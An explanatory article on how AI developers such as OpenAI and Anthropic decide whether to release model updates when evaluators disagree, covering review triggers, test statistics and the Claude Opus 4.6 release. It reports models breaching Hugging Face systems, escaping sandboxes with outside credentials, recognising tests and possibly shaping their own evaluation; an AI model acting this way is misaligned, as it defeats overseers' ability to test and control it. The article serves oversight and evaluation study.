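# How organisations decide whether to release an AI model update when their own experts disagree

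## Who takes part in the decision, and which changes are reviewed

Companies that build large AI models often change them. They train a model further, rewrite the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, connect it to new tools such as a web browser, or open it to more users. Each of these changes is a model update, whether the model is already in use or still in preparation. Before an update takes effect, someone has to make a go/no-go decision: proceed, hold the update, or proceed under conditions. The decision is hard when one group of experts recommends going ahead, another objects, and the tests are inconclusive, meaning that either an acceptable or an unacceptable model could have produced the results.

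A small change in training can have wide effects because a model uses many of the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for different tasks. Further training adjusts the weights until the model does better on a chosen set of examples, but this can also change its answers to questions outside that set. Nobody can reliably tell from the new weights which answers have changed, so testers have to try the model on a limited number of tasks. For example, a company that trains a model to be more persistent at programming tasks may also make it more persistent in looking for a way around a security barrier. If no test contains such a barrier, every score can stay the same or improve despite this change.

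Updates that don't change the weights can matter as much as those that do. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy for managing its most severe risks, ChatGPT developer OpenAI may argue that a model is safe on several grounds, including that it has no channel through which it could act. Adding a tool can invalidate that argument without any training. Protections can also differ between groups of users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its contractors' chats without bioweapon filters for eleven months.

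### The three roles

Evaluators test a model and report the results. They are responsible for making sure the test measures what they claim, and for reporting its limits frankly. Some are employees and others come from outside. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these evaluators may see unfinished versions of a model, source code and training data, and may question the researchers. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,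 Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Safety staff use test results and other evidence to judge whether the risk is acceptable. They focus mainly on residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. At OpenAI, this is done by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders from different departments. They are accountable for their judgement and the reasons they give for it.

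The decision-maker has the authority to approve the update and answers for the outcome. At OpenAI this is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and the role's listed duties include "accepting any residual risks". Similarly, in armed forces, engineers and testers describe the hazards that remain in a system, and a commander or programme manager formally accepts the risk of using it. This acceptance establishes who knew about the hazards and chose to go ahead, but it does not make the system safer.

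Approval can also involve more than one body. When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk (the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose), the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the company's risk report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Trust is a separate body with a say in who sits on the board.

This division of work helps show where a disagreement lies. Two evaluators may dispute whether a test was sound. Safety staff may accept the test but differ over how much danger the score indicates. A decision-maker may agree with the safety staff about the danger but think the update's benefits justify it. More testing can help with the first two disputes but will not settle the third.

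### The evidence they see

Most of the numerical evidence comes from automated tests, in which a program gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. Because the tasks are fixed, evaluators can run them on both the old version and the new one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company relies on these tests because it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and slower methods cannot keep up. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. The score is a proxy for that ability, since a model that does well on written questions about laboratory work may not be of real help to someone in a laboratory.

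Hands-on testing by experts comes closer to answering the real question, but it costs much more. Specialists work with the model for days or months, or run laboratory studies with people who use it. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, before launching GPT-4o. The testers had several months and saw versions from different stages of training, so some of their findings were about earlier versions than the one released.

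Evaluators also try to provoke failures, which is known as red-teaming. They look for wordings that get past a model's refusals, or put the model in situations where breaking a rule would help it finish a task. To estimate what a determined attacker could obtain, OpenAI tests a variant of the model that almost never refuses. It also sets teams of its strongest models to work on escaping from their own test environments, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Finding a failure is strong evidence that it can happen, while a search that finds none is weaker evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do.

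Comparisons on live users differ from other tests because they expose some people to the update's risks while the company is still deciding whether to release it to everyone. The company gives the new version to a fraction of its users and compares them with those still on the old one. This works well for learning which version people prefer and how often common faults occur, but poorly for learning about a harm that occurs in one conversation in ten million.

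### Three stages of approval

A model may need approval before or during training, before employees use it for their own work, and before outsiders get it. OpenAI now requires a safety review for each move from one stage to the next. During training, the company knows least about how the model will behave, so it relies on isolation and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. As access widens, safety depends more on how the model itself behaves. Although OpenAI requires the reviews, it says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG.

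Approval at the training stage is the newest of the three. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and its guidelines do not cover internal use or release, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Anthropic made a decision even earlier in the process, when it delayed pre-training, the first phase of building a model. It moved the start for its next frontier model from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.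 Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better safeguards in place first.

Internal use needs its own decision because a model can do damage from inside the company that built it. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused all work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also committed to having government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review that precedes internal deployment. The report also covers Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release and which is more capable than its Claude Mythos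 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A rule that applied only to external release would not cover such a model.

### Which changes trigger a review

No company can put every adjustment through a full review, so each needs a rule for telling which updates qualify. OpenAI's rule is in section 3.2 of the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. A release, or a change to an earlier release, comes under the framework if it could plausibly bring a model to a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks that go with that threshold. (A Safeguards Report sets out the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work.) OpenAI gives four examples:

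- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks by itself, that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only employees use it
- any significant change in the conditions under which people use an existing model, if the change makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable; letting customers train the model further, publishing its weights and adding major features are the cases named
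- incremental updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large increases in capability

A footnote narrows the fourth example for models that OpenAI derives from a parent model below the "High" capability threshold, the lower of the framework's two. OpenAI may distil the parent (train a new, usually smaller model to imitate it), fine-tune it (train it further, usually on a narrow set of examples) or quantise it (store its weights less precisely to save computing power). The resulting models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This makes sense for capability, since a compressed copy seldom outperforms its original, but fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to help with a dangerous request without making it more capable.

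The SAG makes the final decision when it is unclear whether an update comes under the framework. It has less authority over whether the update is released, where it only makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. But Section 3.2 does not require the team behind an update to bring unclear cases to the SAG.

The fourth example is also difficult to apply in practice, because OpenAI commits to running its automated tests on every covered model. An incremental update is covered only if its capability has risen unexpectedly, and the tests are the obvious way to discover that. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, partly fills the gap. It provides for lighter tests at certain points, including the release of an updated model, though OpenAI says only that it "may" run them. The duty is firmer for models under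 the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will update its report on such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's abilities, new integrations have raised the risk, or a serious incident has occurred. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

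Whether an update is reviewed also depends on the type of harm it could cause. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It would not cover an update that made a model better at manipulating its users, because OpenAI handles persuasion under other policies. The Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also covers manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

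Anthropic relies more on scheduled reviews. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which focuses on catastrophic risks, requires Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models together, every three to six months according to SiliconANGLE. The policy also allows off-cycle updates on the risks of individual models, a procedure that Anthropic (2026) refined in May. Separately, the company promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that is clearly more capable than its Claude Opus 4.5. Mathur reports that it also assesses significant advances in training methods before adopting them, so some changes are reviewed before there is a new model to test. A minor update between two Risk Reports would normally wait for the next one.

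Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ties its safeguards to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies, and describes DeepMind's as based on "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. There are separate levels for misuse, for automated AI research and for misalignment, in which the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. As a model approaches a level, the policy calls for stronger security and limits on deployment. The levels apply equally to new models and small updates, which is an advantage over rules based on the size of the change, but someone still has to measure the updated model. Because Anthropic reports regularly, it must at least look again by a set date, even if nobody has noticed a change. Medical regulators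 and armed forces have faced the same problem for longer, and have rules on when a changed device or weapon needs fresh approval.

### How an update can fall outside review

In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the press that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The rule on reviews has the same weakness. Under section 3.2, a model still in development comes under the framework only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release. If OpenAI underestimates that risk, it skips the review that might have corrected the estimate.

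OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on any model at or above the capability of Sol, one of its earlier models, which takes roughly 20% more computing. Someone must still estimate how a new model compares with Sol to apply that rule. OpenAI also has a new rule that it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, which requires no such estimate because anyone can see whether a model has tools. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

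People hold five main views on what should happen when experts disagree about an update under review. One is that a single leader should hear the objections, decide, and be accountable for the result. Another is that the organisation should decide before the test which results would permit release, so that nobody can change the criteria afterwards. A third, more cautious view is that the update should be held until those who want it have shown that it is safe. Advocates of staged rollout would release the update to a small group, widen access only if nothing goes wrong, and be ready throughout to return to the previous version (a rollback). Others think that an organisation under pressure to release should not be the only judge of its own update, and that someone outside it needs a veto.

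## What an inconclusive test says about the risk

People with any of these five views have to start from the same test results. A clean result makes a serious flaw less likely. How much less depends on the number of trials, how often the test finds such a flaw when there is one, and whether the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If a result is inconclusive, evaluators need to know why before they plan more work. More trials will help if there were too few, but not if the test cannot detect the flaw.

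### How a test can leave the question open

If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 trials of the same kind of task, evaluators cannot conclude that it never will, but they can put an upper bound on how often it misbehaves on such tasks. When there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"), which here is 3 in 1,000.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, the evaluators would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The approximation is good once n is above 30.

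Even a low bound can allow many failures. A model that fails 3 times in 1,000 and handles a million such tasks a day will fail 3,000 times a day. To bring the bound down to one in ten million, evaluators would need 30 million trials without a failure. But the bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Drug regulators require companies to apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

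The rule also assumes that the test catches every failure that occurs. If the test is too weak to detect a fault, evaluators will miss it however often they run the test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine the results of medical studies, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

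Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) Anthropic's main audit of the model's behaviour used only text. In a small pilot, testers let the model operate a simulated desktop computer, and it did harmful things that it had rarely or never done in the text tests. In one case it used a spreadsheet to write instructions for making a chemical weapon. The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results in the pilot, so the weakness was not new.

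A weak test can also underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic measured how much Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of machine-learning code. With the company's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, the best result was a 190-fold speed-up. With an experimental scaffold, the same model achieved a 427-fold speed-up.

Other tests stop being informative because every new model passes them. Evaluators use many capability tests to rule out danger, because a model that fails a simplified version of a dangerous task probably cannot do the real one. A pass is much weaker evidence, since the simplified version leaves out much of what makes the real task hard. Once dangerous and harmless models would both pass, the result does not help distinguish them. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic concluded that it could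 no longer use its cyber benchmarks to track progress. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argues that a developer whose model passes every test for a property should either presume that the model has the property or find better tests.

Test results can also conflict. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 two long virology exercises. It took a score above 0.8 as a sign that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it uses for more dangerous models, and a score below 0.5 as a sign that it did not. Opus 4.6 scored 0.9 on the first exercise and 0.79 on the second, on which the older Opus 4.5 had scored 0.845. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4.6 regardless of this conflict.

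In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that only days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Two months before, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. METR's figures fall on either side of a doubling, but they are for a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. The two sides would have to agree on which model and which measure should count before anyone runs another test.

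A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Some models' reasoning includes remarks that a situation looks artificial. If a model also behaves better in such situations, a clean test result is poor evidence of how it will behave in use. More trials of the same kind do not help, because even 10,000 clean runs only put a limit on the rate of misbehaviour under test conditions. Evaluators should give a clean result less weight when they see signs that the model recognised the test. Those signs do not prove that it behaves worse in use, since a well-behaved model may recognise tests too.

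### Why two careful people can reach opposite decisions

Suppose a test finds a serious flaw in 60% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of those without it. An update passes the test. Beforehand, a cautious member of the safety staff put the chance of the flaw at 10%, perhaps because a similar change had gone wrong before. Her more confident colleague put it at 1%, since most changes of this kind had caused no trouble.

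Out of 1,000 updates like this one, the cautious reviewer expects 100 to have the flaw. The test will pass 40 of those, along with 855 of the 900 sound ones. That makes 40 flawed updates among the 895 that pass, so she should now put the chance of a flaw at 4.5%. Her colleague expects only 10 flawed updates. The test will pass 4 of those and about 940 of the 990 sound ones, so he should now put the chance at 0.4%. The clean result cuts both reviewers' odds of a flaw to about 42% of what they were, so his estimate is still roughly a tenth of hers.

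Whether to proceed also depends on the stakes. Say that proceeding gains 1 if the model is sound and loses 50 if it is flawed, while holding the update gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability of a flaw, proceeding is worth (1 − p) − 50p on average. This is zero when p is 1/51, or about 2%. In general:

break-even probability = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

The cautious reviewer, who now puts the risk at 4.5%, recommends holding the update, while her colleague, who puts it at 0.4%, recommends going ahead. Neither has made a mistake, because they agree about the test and the stakes and differ only in their estimates of the risk before the test. A decision-maker who wants to understand the dispute should therefore ask how each reviewer arrived at that earlier estimate.

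With these estimates, the difference between them affects the decision only if the loss is between about 21 and 235 times the gain. If the loss is smaller, both would proceed, and if it is larger, both would hold. Real gains and losses are seldom this easy to compare. The calculation also assumes that holding does no harm, which is wrong if, for example, the update repairs a fault in the version people are using now. The repair then counts as part of the gain.

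### What a further test is worth

Suppose the reviewers can run a follow-up test that finds 80% of flaws, again with a 5% false-alarm rate. Assume for now that it is independent of the original test, so it is just as likely to find a flaw the original test missed as any other flaw.

| Estimated chance of a flaw | Cautious reviewer | Confident reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10% | 1% |
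| After the original test comes back clean | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| If the follow-up is also clean | 1% | 0.09% |
| If the follow-up flags a flaw | 43% | 6% |

Whichever result the follow-up test gives, the two reviewers make the same recommendation, though they still give different probabilities. A clean result lowers the cautious reviewer's estimate below the break-even point of 2%, so both recommend proceeding. A flag raises her colleague's estimate above it, so both recommend holding.

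The same figures set a limit on how much delay the follow-up can justify. The cautious reviewer would otherwise hold the update and gain nothing. She expects the follow-up to give a clean result about 92% of the time, and would then release the update. In about 91% of all cases she would release a sound model and gain 1, and in about 0.9% she would release a flawed one and lose 50. The follow-up is therefore worth an average of 0.46 to her, or 46% of the gain from releasing a sound model. If waiting for it would lose her more than that, she does better to drop the update.

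The test is worth less to her colleague, because he would go ahead without it. It helps him only when it stops a flawed release, and after allowing for false alarms that is worth about 0.12 of the gain. If the delay would lose between 0.12 and 0.46 of the gain, the two will disagree about whether to run the test, even though both know it would settle their argument.

All of this assumes that the two tests miss flaws independently. Of 100 flawed models, the original test misses 40, and an independent follow-up would miss 8 of those. But two tests often miss the same flaws. In the worst case, all 20 models that the follow-up misses are among the 40, so 20 get through instead of 8. After two clean results, the cautious reviewer should then put the risk at 2.4%, which is still above the break-even point. She would hold the update whatever the follow-up showed, so the test has no value to her.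 If she wrongly assumed independence, she would put the risk at 1% and release the update.

A weaker test that works differently from the original can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that resembles it. With the same rate of false alarms, an independent follow-up that found only 60% of flaws would lower the cautious reviewer's estimate to 1.9%, just below the break-even point. The overlapping test finds 80% of flaws but leaves her estimate above that point.

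Different tests can easily share a blind spot. In Anthropic's main audit of Opus 4.6, a version of Opus 4.5 conducted and scored all of the roughly 2,400 automated investigations. If Opus 4.5 tends to overlook some kind of misconduct, it could have overlooked it in every one. Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. The company thought the risk from this was not significant, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous aims in the model, but it acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way. Tests that otherwise have nothing in common can also share a blind spot if the model recognises each one as a test and behaves well because of it.

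### The release of Claude Opus 4.6

In late January 2026, Anthropic asked Apollo Research to look for signs that Opus 4.6 was misaligned. Apollo received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. Its preliminary tests found no serious misalignment, but the model's output often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo believed it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. In their summary for the system card, Apollo and Anthropic wrote that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

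That was a sound way to report the result. Apollo did not know how often its tests would catch a misaligned model that recognised them, so nobody could calculate how far a clean result should lower the estimated risk. Apollo could truthfully have written that it had found no serious misalignment, but many readers would have taken this as reassurance.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days testing whether an early version of Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research, and found no instance of it. The model may have recognised more tests than it mentioned. It mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models, but when the Institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. The Institute also warned that the model might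 behave differently if it had a real opportunity for sabotage, or might sabotage research too rarely for the tests to detect it.

Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February, less than two weeks after Apollo first received the model. That left Apollo no time to run the experiments it had in mind. The case for delaying the release to run them depends on how likely they were to find a flaw that the other tests had missed, and on whether Anthropic would have held back the release if they had found one.

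Anthropic had a different problem in deciding whether Opus 4.6 had reached the capability threshold it calls AI R&D-4, at which a model could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Most of the company's automated tests could no longer distinguish models that had this ability from those that didn't. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. The model also achieved a 427-fold speed-up, above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equated with about 40 hours of expert work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

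The survey asked whether three months of improvements to the model's scaffold and tools would, more likely than not, make it able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do so. Anthropic contacted all five people who gave the higher answers, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with those. It reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final count as 0 of 16.

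METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examines the same argument in Anthropic's February report, concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall level of risk. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. That is far too coarse for a decision that may depend on whether the chance is above or below a few per cent. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help rule the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

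Another weakness of the follow-up was that Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. Any of the other eleven might also have misread the question, but Anthropic didn't ask them to reconsider, so corrections could only make the risk look lower. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. By METR's count, the other fifteen people all ended up below 50%, and it expected Anthropic to correct its risk report accordingly.

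METR also questioned whether the survey measured the right thing. AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing researchers, for instance by writing code, running experiments and analysing results while people chose the direction. A unanimous and well-founded "no" to the survey's question would not rule out this kind of acceleration.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from this source was very low. It based this on evidence from outside the risk report, namely its own evaluations of the model and several months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down. Anthropic described its case as "more tenuous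 than for any previous model". Because it could not be sure, it prepared the sabotage risk report that it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic's later system cards rely on

Since then, Anthropic has often judged a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In May 2026, it concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. In July, it argued in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

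Comparing a new model with an earlier one can be more informative than a score, because evaluators run the same tests on both and many of the tests' faults cancel out. But if they overlooked a flaw in the earlier model, they are likely to overlook it in the new one. The judgement of the earlier model can also change. By September, Anthropic's overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low" rather than "very low". And many small increases can add up to a dangerous ability without any single comparison looking alarming. Anthropic gave this as a reason for not relying on one of its biology tests when it assessed Opus 4.6.

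Models of similar ability can also behave differently. According to its card, Opus 5.5 performed only modestly differently from Claude Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests. But when Anthropic tested models as agents, without the extra safeguards used in the released product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

Anthropic also looked for weaknesses that would prevent Opus 5.5 from being dangerous. It had judged that certain weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 below its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. This is stronger evidence than a pass on an easy test, if the missing skill is necessary and a better scaffold could not supply it.

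Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model isolated. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

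Taken alone, that would be a large improvement. But both new versions also expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The fall could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use, and it had already listed undetected test recognition among the limitations of its August risk report.

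To compensate, the company also uses monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works. The transcripts are especially useful because they record real work, so they are less likely to miss what a staged test misses. They are still a poor way to find behaviour that is very rare or that depends on circumstances employees seldom create.

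Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but he thinks decisions close to a threshold still depend on an overall impression of the data. He wants Anthropic to state what biology score would have crossed the CB-2 threshold. He adds that the company's judgement usually leads to good decisions.

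## The case for letting one accountable leader decide

Tests cannot determine how much an update is worth, and neither evaluators nor safety staff have the job of weighing its possible harm against its benefits. Those who favour a single leader would give that job to one named person, who would hear the objections, decide, and answer for the result, whether that was a harmful release or a needless delay.

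On this view, advisers should not be able to block the decision, because they do not bear the consequences of delay. If colleagues blame an adviser for a bad release but never for a late one, the adviser has a reason to object too often. The two reviewers disagreed about an update that would gain 1 if it was sound and lose 50 if it was flawed, so releasing it made sense if the chance of a flaw was below about 2%. An adviser who feels the whole loss but only a tenth of the gain would want that chance to be below 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 50), or about 0.2%. With a veto, this adviser would stop the update even if they accepted the confident reviewer's estimate of 0.4%.

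Vetoes also add up. Suppose five advisers review every update independently, and each objects to 60% of the flawed ones and, by mistake, to 10% of the sound ones. If any of the five can stop an update, only 59% of sound updates get through, along with 1% of flawed ones. A leader who listens to all five and holds an update when at least two object would release 92% of sound updates and 9% of flawed ones. Which rule is better depends on how common flaws are. With the same gain and loss as before, the average value of an update under each rule is:

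| Share of updates with a flaw | Any adviser can block | Leader holds after two objections |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The leader's rule does better as long as fewer than about 8% of updates are flawed. Above that, the vetoes do better, but a leader who knew flaws were that common could choose to hold an update after a single objection and get the same result. A leader who hears every objection and bears the full gains and losses can therefore always do at least as well as a committee with vetoes. Critics have to show that objections fail to reach the leader or that the leader has reasons to discount them. OpenAI has published its procedure in enough detail to check for both problems.

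### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

The procedure is in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which still appears to be the latest published text. OpenAI announced a change to the framework in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the change a rewrite, but in its own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework so that it covers training and deployment together.

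The process starts with the automated tests. Staff put the results, and any observations that should affect how readers interpret them, into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the SAG. OpenAI does not specify which staff write the report. An evaluator who thinks a test missed something would want the report to include that doubt, but whoever compiles it decides whether the doubt is noteworthy.

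OpenAI lists three ways in which the SAG can respond:

- It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend the safeguards that go with it.
- It can find that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action. If the automated scores are below the levels set in advance, the SAG may reach this finding, but it does not have to.
- It can recommend a "deep dive", such as hands-on testing by experts, if it needs more evidence.

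An inconclusive test would normally lead to a deep dive. The framework sets no limit on how long one may take or how many the SAG may request. It also has no rule for what happens if a deep dive leaves the experts as divided as before, so someone then has to decide based on the available evidence.

If the model has crossed a threshold, or seems likely to, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. In it, they match each way the model could cause severe harm with protections, estimate the risk that remains, and note any important limitations of the information. For example, if malicious users might ask a model to help them break into computers, the protections could include training the model to refuse, monitoring to catch users who get past the refusals, or restricting access to trusted customers. Many of these protections carry over from earlier releases, so OpenAI expects most deployments to need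 few new ones.

The SAG then has three options. It can declare itself confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and recommend deployment. It can ask for more evidence that they work. Or it can find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones, or different conditions of deployment, that would make the risk acceptable. Simply recommending against release is not an option, though the SAG could achieve much the same by asking for safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build. OpenAI also asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still dealing with the severe risk. The SAG must therefore consider the downsides of delay, which partly answers the complaint that advisers ignore them.

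When the SAG judges safeguards, it also considers what other developers have released. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must rigorously confirm the rival's release, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

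Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate ("OpenAI Leadership") makes the go/no-go decision after receiving the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The leader must be "informed by" the group's recommendations, which is a weaker requirement than a duty to follow them or explain a departure from them.

### The rules on the Safety Advisory Group

Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and Leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to keep experience in the group while bringing in fresh views. The chair is expected to rotate. Leadership also decides how much money and staff to put into carrying out the framework, including extra work on safeguards.

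When the SAG needs a final decision, the chair makes it. If most members opposed a release and the chair supported it, the SAG's recommendation would be to release. Appendix B does not require a vote, or a note telling the chief executive how many members disagreed. A conscientious chair would pass on the disagreement anyway, but a chief executive who receives only the recommendation may not learn that the experts were divided, and the argument for a single leader depends on that leader hearing the objections.

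Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI writes that the group cannot "filibuster", a term from the United States Senate for blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. The rule prevents a few advisers from delaying an update indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more studies. But it is broader than that purpose requires, because Leadership can decide without first giving the SAG a fair amount of time to advise. A deadline for the SAG's advice would have prevented the same delays and still guaranteed that Leadership received the advice.

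If OpenAI's understanding of a risk changes suddenly, it can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with Leadership.

The SAG's membership rules in Appendix B call only for a diversity of perspectives, so people who build or sell the product could outnumber those who work on safety. OpenAI's announcement of version 2, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, described the SAG as a team of "internal safety leaders", but the rules don't require that.

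Some of this arrangement goes back to December 2023. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a dedicated Preparedness team tested models, forecast risks and sent the SAG regular reports. The first version also limited deployment and development based on a model's risk level, according to AGORA's AI policy database entry, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Version 2 keeps the SAG but does not mention the Preparedness team by name.

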